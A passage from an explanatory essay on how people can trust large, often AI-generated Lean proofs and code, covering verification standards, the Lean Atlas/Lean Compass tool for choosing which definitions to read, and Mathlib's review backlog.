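Supporters of reading intent have a good reply to the access example. The shop could have added one sentence to its specification:

> Apart from support staff issuing refunds, nobody's permissions change.

If the shop has 6 roles and 40 protected actions, a program can compare all 240 combinations before and after the change. It would report that support staff had gained a second permission. This is more reliable than a reviewer's memory of where else the shop uses `is_trusted`.

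But someone has to think of that sentence, and people often learn which conditions matter by reading code. Each side is right about some software. A team can stop reading code if automatic checks cover every failure that would do serious harm. A Lean proof meets this condition, and the colour change nearly does. Most payment systems don't, so their developers should read both the intent and the code.

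### Standards for proofs

In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, Chow, Liao and Qin (2026) expect AI systems to produce far more formal proofs than people can read line by line. Their Lean project, which proves a 1982 theorem about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, has 1,945,081 lines. One person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than three years full-time to finish it. They conclude that people should trust a small kernel and a list of axioms, and read only the definitions and theorem statements.

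| Standard | What it protects against | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading of the statement and definitions | a correct proof of the wrong theorem | an expert's time | Gouëzel found an error in the only line he checked |
| A list of axioms | a proof that assumes its result | one line of code | it exposed 19 of 44 apparent proofs in one test |
| Several independent checkers | a bug in one kernel | minutes or hours of computing | an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected the false Collatz proof |
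| A reproducible build | a result that others can't obtain from the published files | a record of exact versions | different people got identical files for the Riemann proof |
| A readable account | a theorem that teaches nobody anything | weeks to years of work | mathematicians are still trying to explain the Riemann proof |

The four standards that take less effort to meet should apply to any proof that other people will rely on. A readable account can come later, because the theorem's truth doesn't depend on it. Chow and colleagues suggest generating such accounts from the checked proof, but treat them as explanations rather than evidence that the theorem is true.

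Chow and colleagues also show how to state a claim precisely. They say that their two main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and they don't claim this for the rest of the project. They name the exact release of their code and their Lean version, 4.29.0, so that anyone can repeat the check. That version is older than 4.33.0, whose release notes list several soundness bugs, so people should also recheck the proof with a newer kernel, although nothing suggests that it relies on one of those bugs.

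### How Lean Atlas chooses what people must read

Reading a theorem's statement and its definitions can still be a lot of work, because definitions build on other definitions. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, shortens the list of things to read by skipping proofs, but it can't skip the contents of definitions. A definition consists of a type, such as "a property of functions", and a body that specifies which property, so a different body can completely change the meaning of any theorem that uses the definition.

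The part of Lean Atlas that makes the selection, Lean Compass, works like this:

1. It starts with the theorem that people want to rely on.
2. It adds everything from the project that the theorem's statement mentions, and ignores the proof.
3. For each definition on the list, it adds everything that the type or the body mentions.
4. If it reaches another theorem, it again follows the statement and ignores the proof.
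5. When it finds nothing new, it adds every axiom in the project.

Suppose a theorem says that every *tame* function has a largest value. The project defines "tame" using its own definition of "bounded", and the proof uses 200 lemmas and a definition of "grid". Lean Compass lists the theorem, "tame" and "bounded". A mistake in "tame" would change what the theorem means, but nobody has to read the definition of "grid", because if it is wrong, the proof either fails or still proves the same statement.

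The 93.8% reduction that Yanahama and Sannai report comes from the theorem about Brownian motion (the random movement of particles), where the list fell from 227 items to 14:

> 1 − 14/227 = 93.8%

The average reduction was about 99% for theorems about prime numbers, 69% for a physics library and 27.3% for a cryptography project. Lean Compass helps most when a project has many lemmas and few definitions. It will often help less with verified programs, because the program is itself a definition that the theorem mentions. For example, it would list the payroll's whole sorting function, although someone who trusts the specification doesn't need to read it.

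These percentages count items rather than checking time, and one subtle definition can take longer to check than fifty simple ones. The tool assumes Mathlib is correct, so its list for the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge stated entirely in Mathlib's terms, should contain only the theorem itself. But each list covers only the selected theorem, so anyone who borrows an intermediate lemma from Alpöge's library has to run the tool again for that lemma and read what it lists.

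Mathlib's maintainers already treat changes to meaning more strictly than changes to proofs. Contributors can mark a simple pull request as "easy" for quick approval, but generally not if it changes more than 25 lines, adds a definition, or alters an existing definition or theorem statement. Even a three-line edit to a definition usually needs a proper review, because it could change what hundreds of theorems mean.

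Reviewers still can't keep up, and Mathlib had nearly 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, describes Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's proposal for a separate library called "merely true", where AI-generated contributions could go instead of joining Mathlib's queue. Such a library could accept messy proofs as long as someone had read the statements and definitions. Mathlib's stricter rules on style and generality could then be kept for the code that everyone else builds on.
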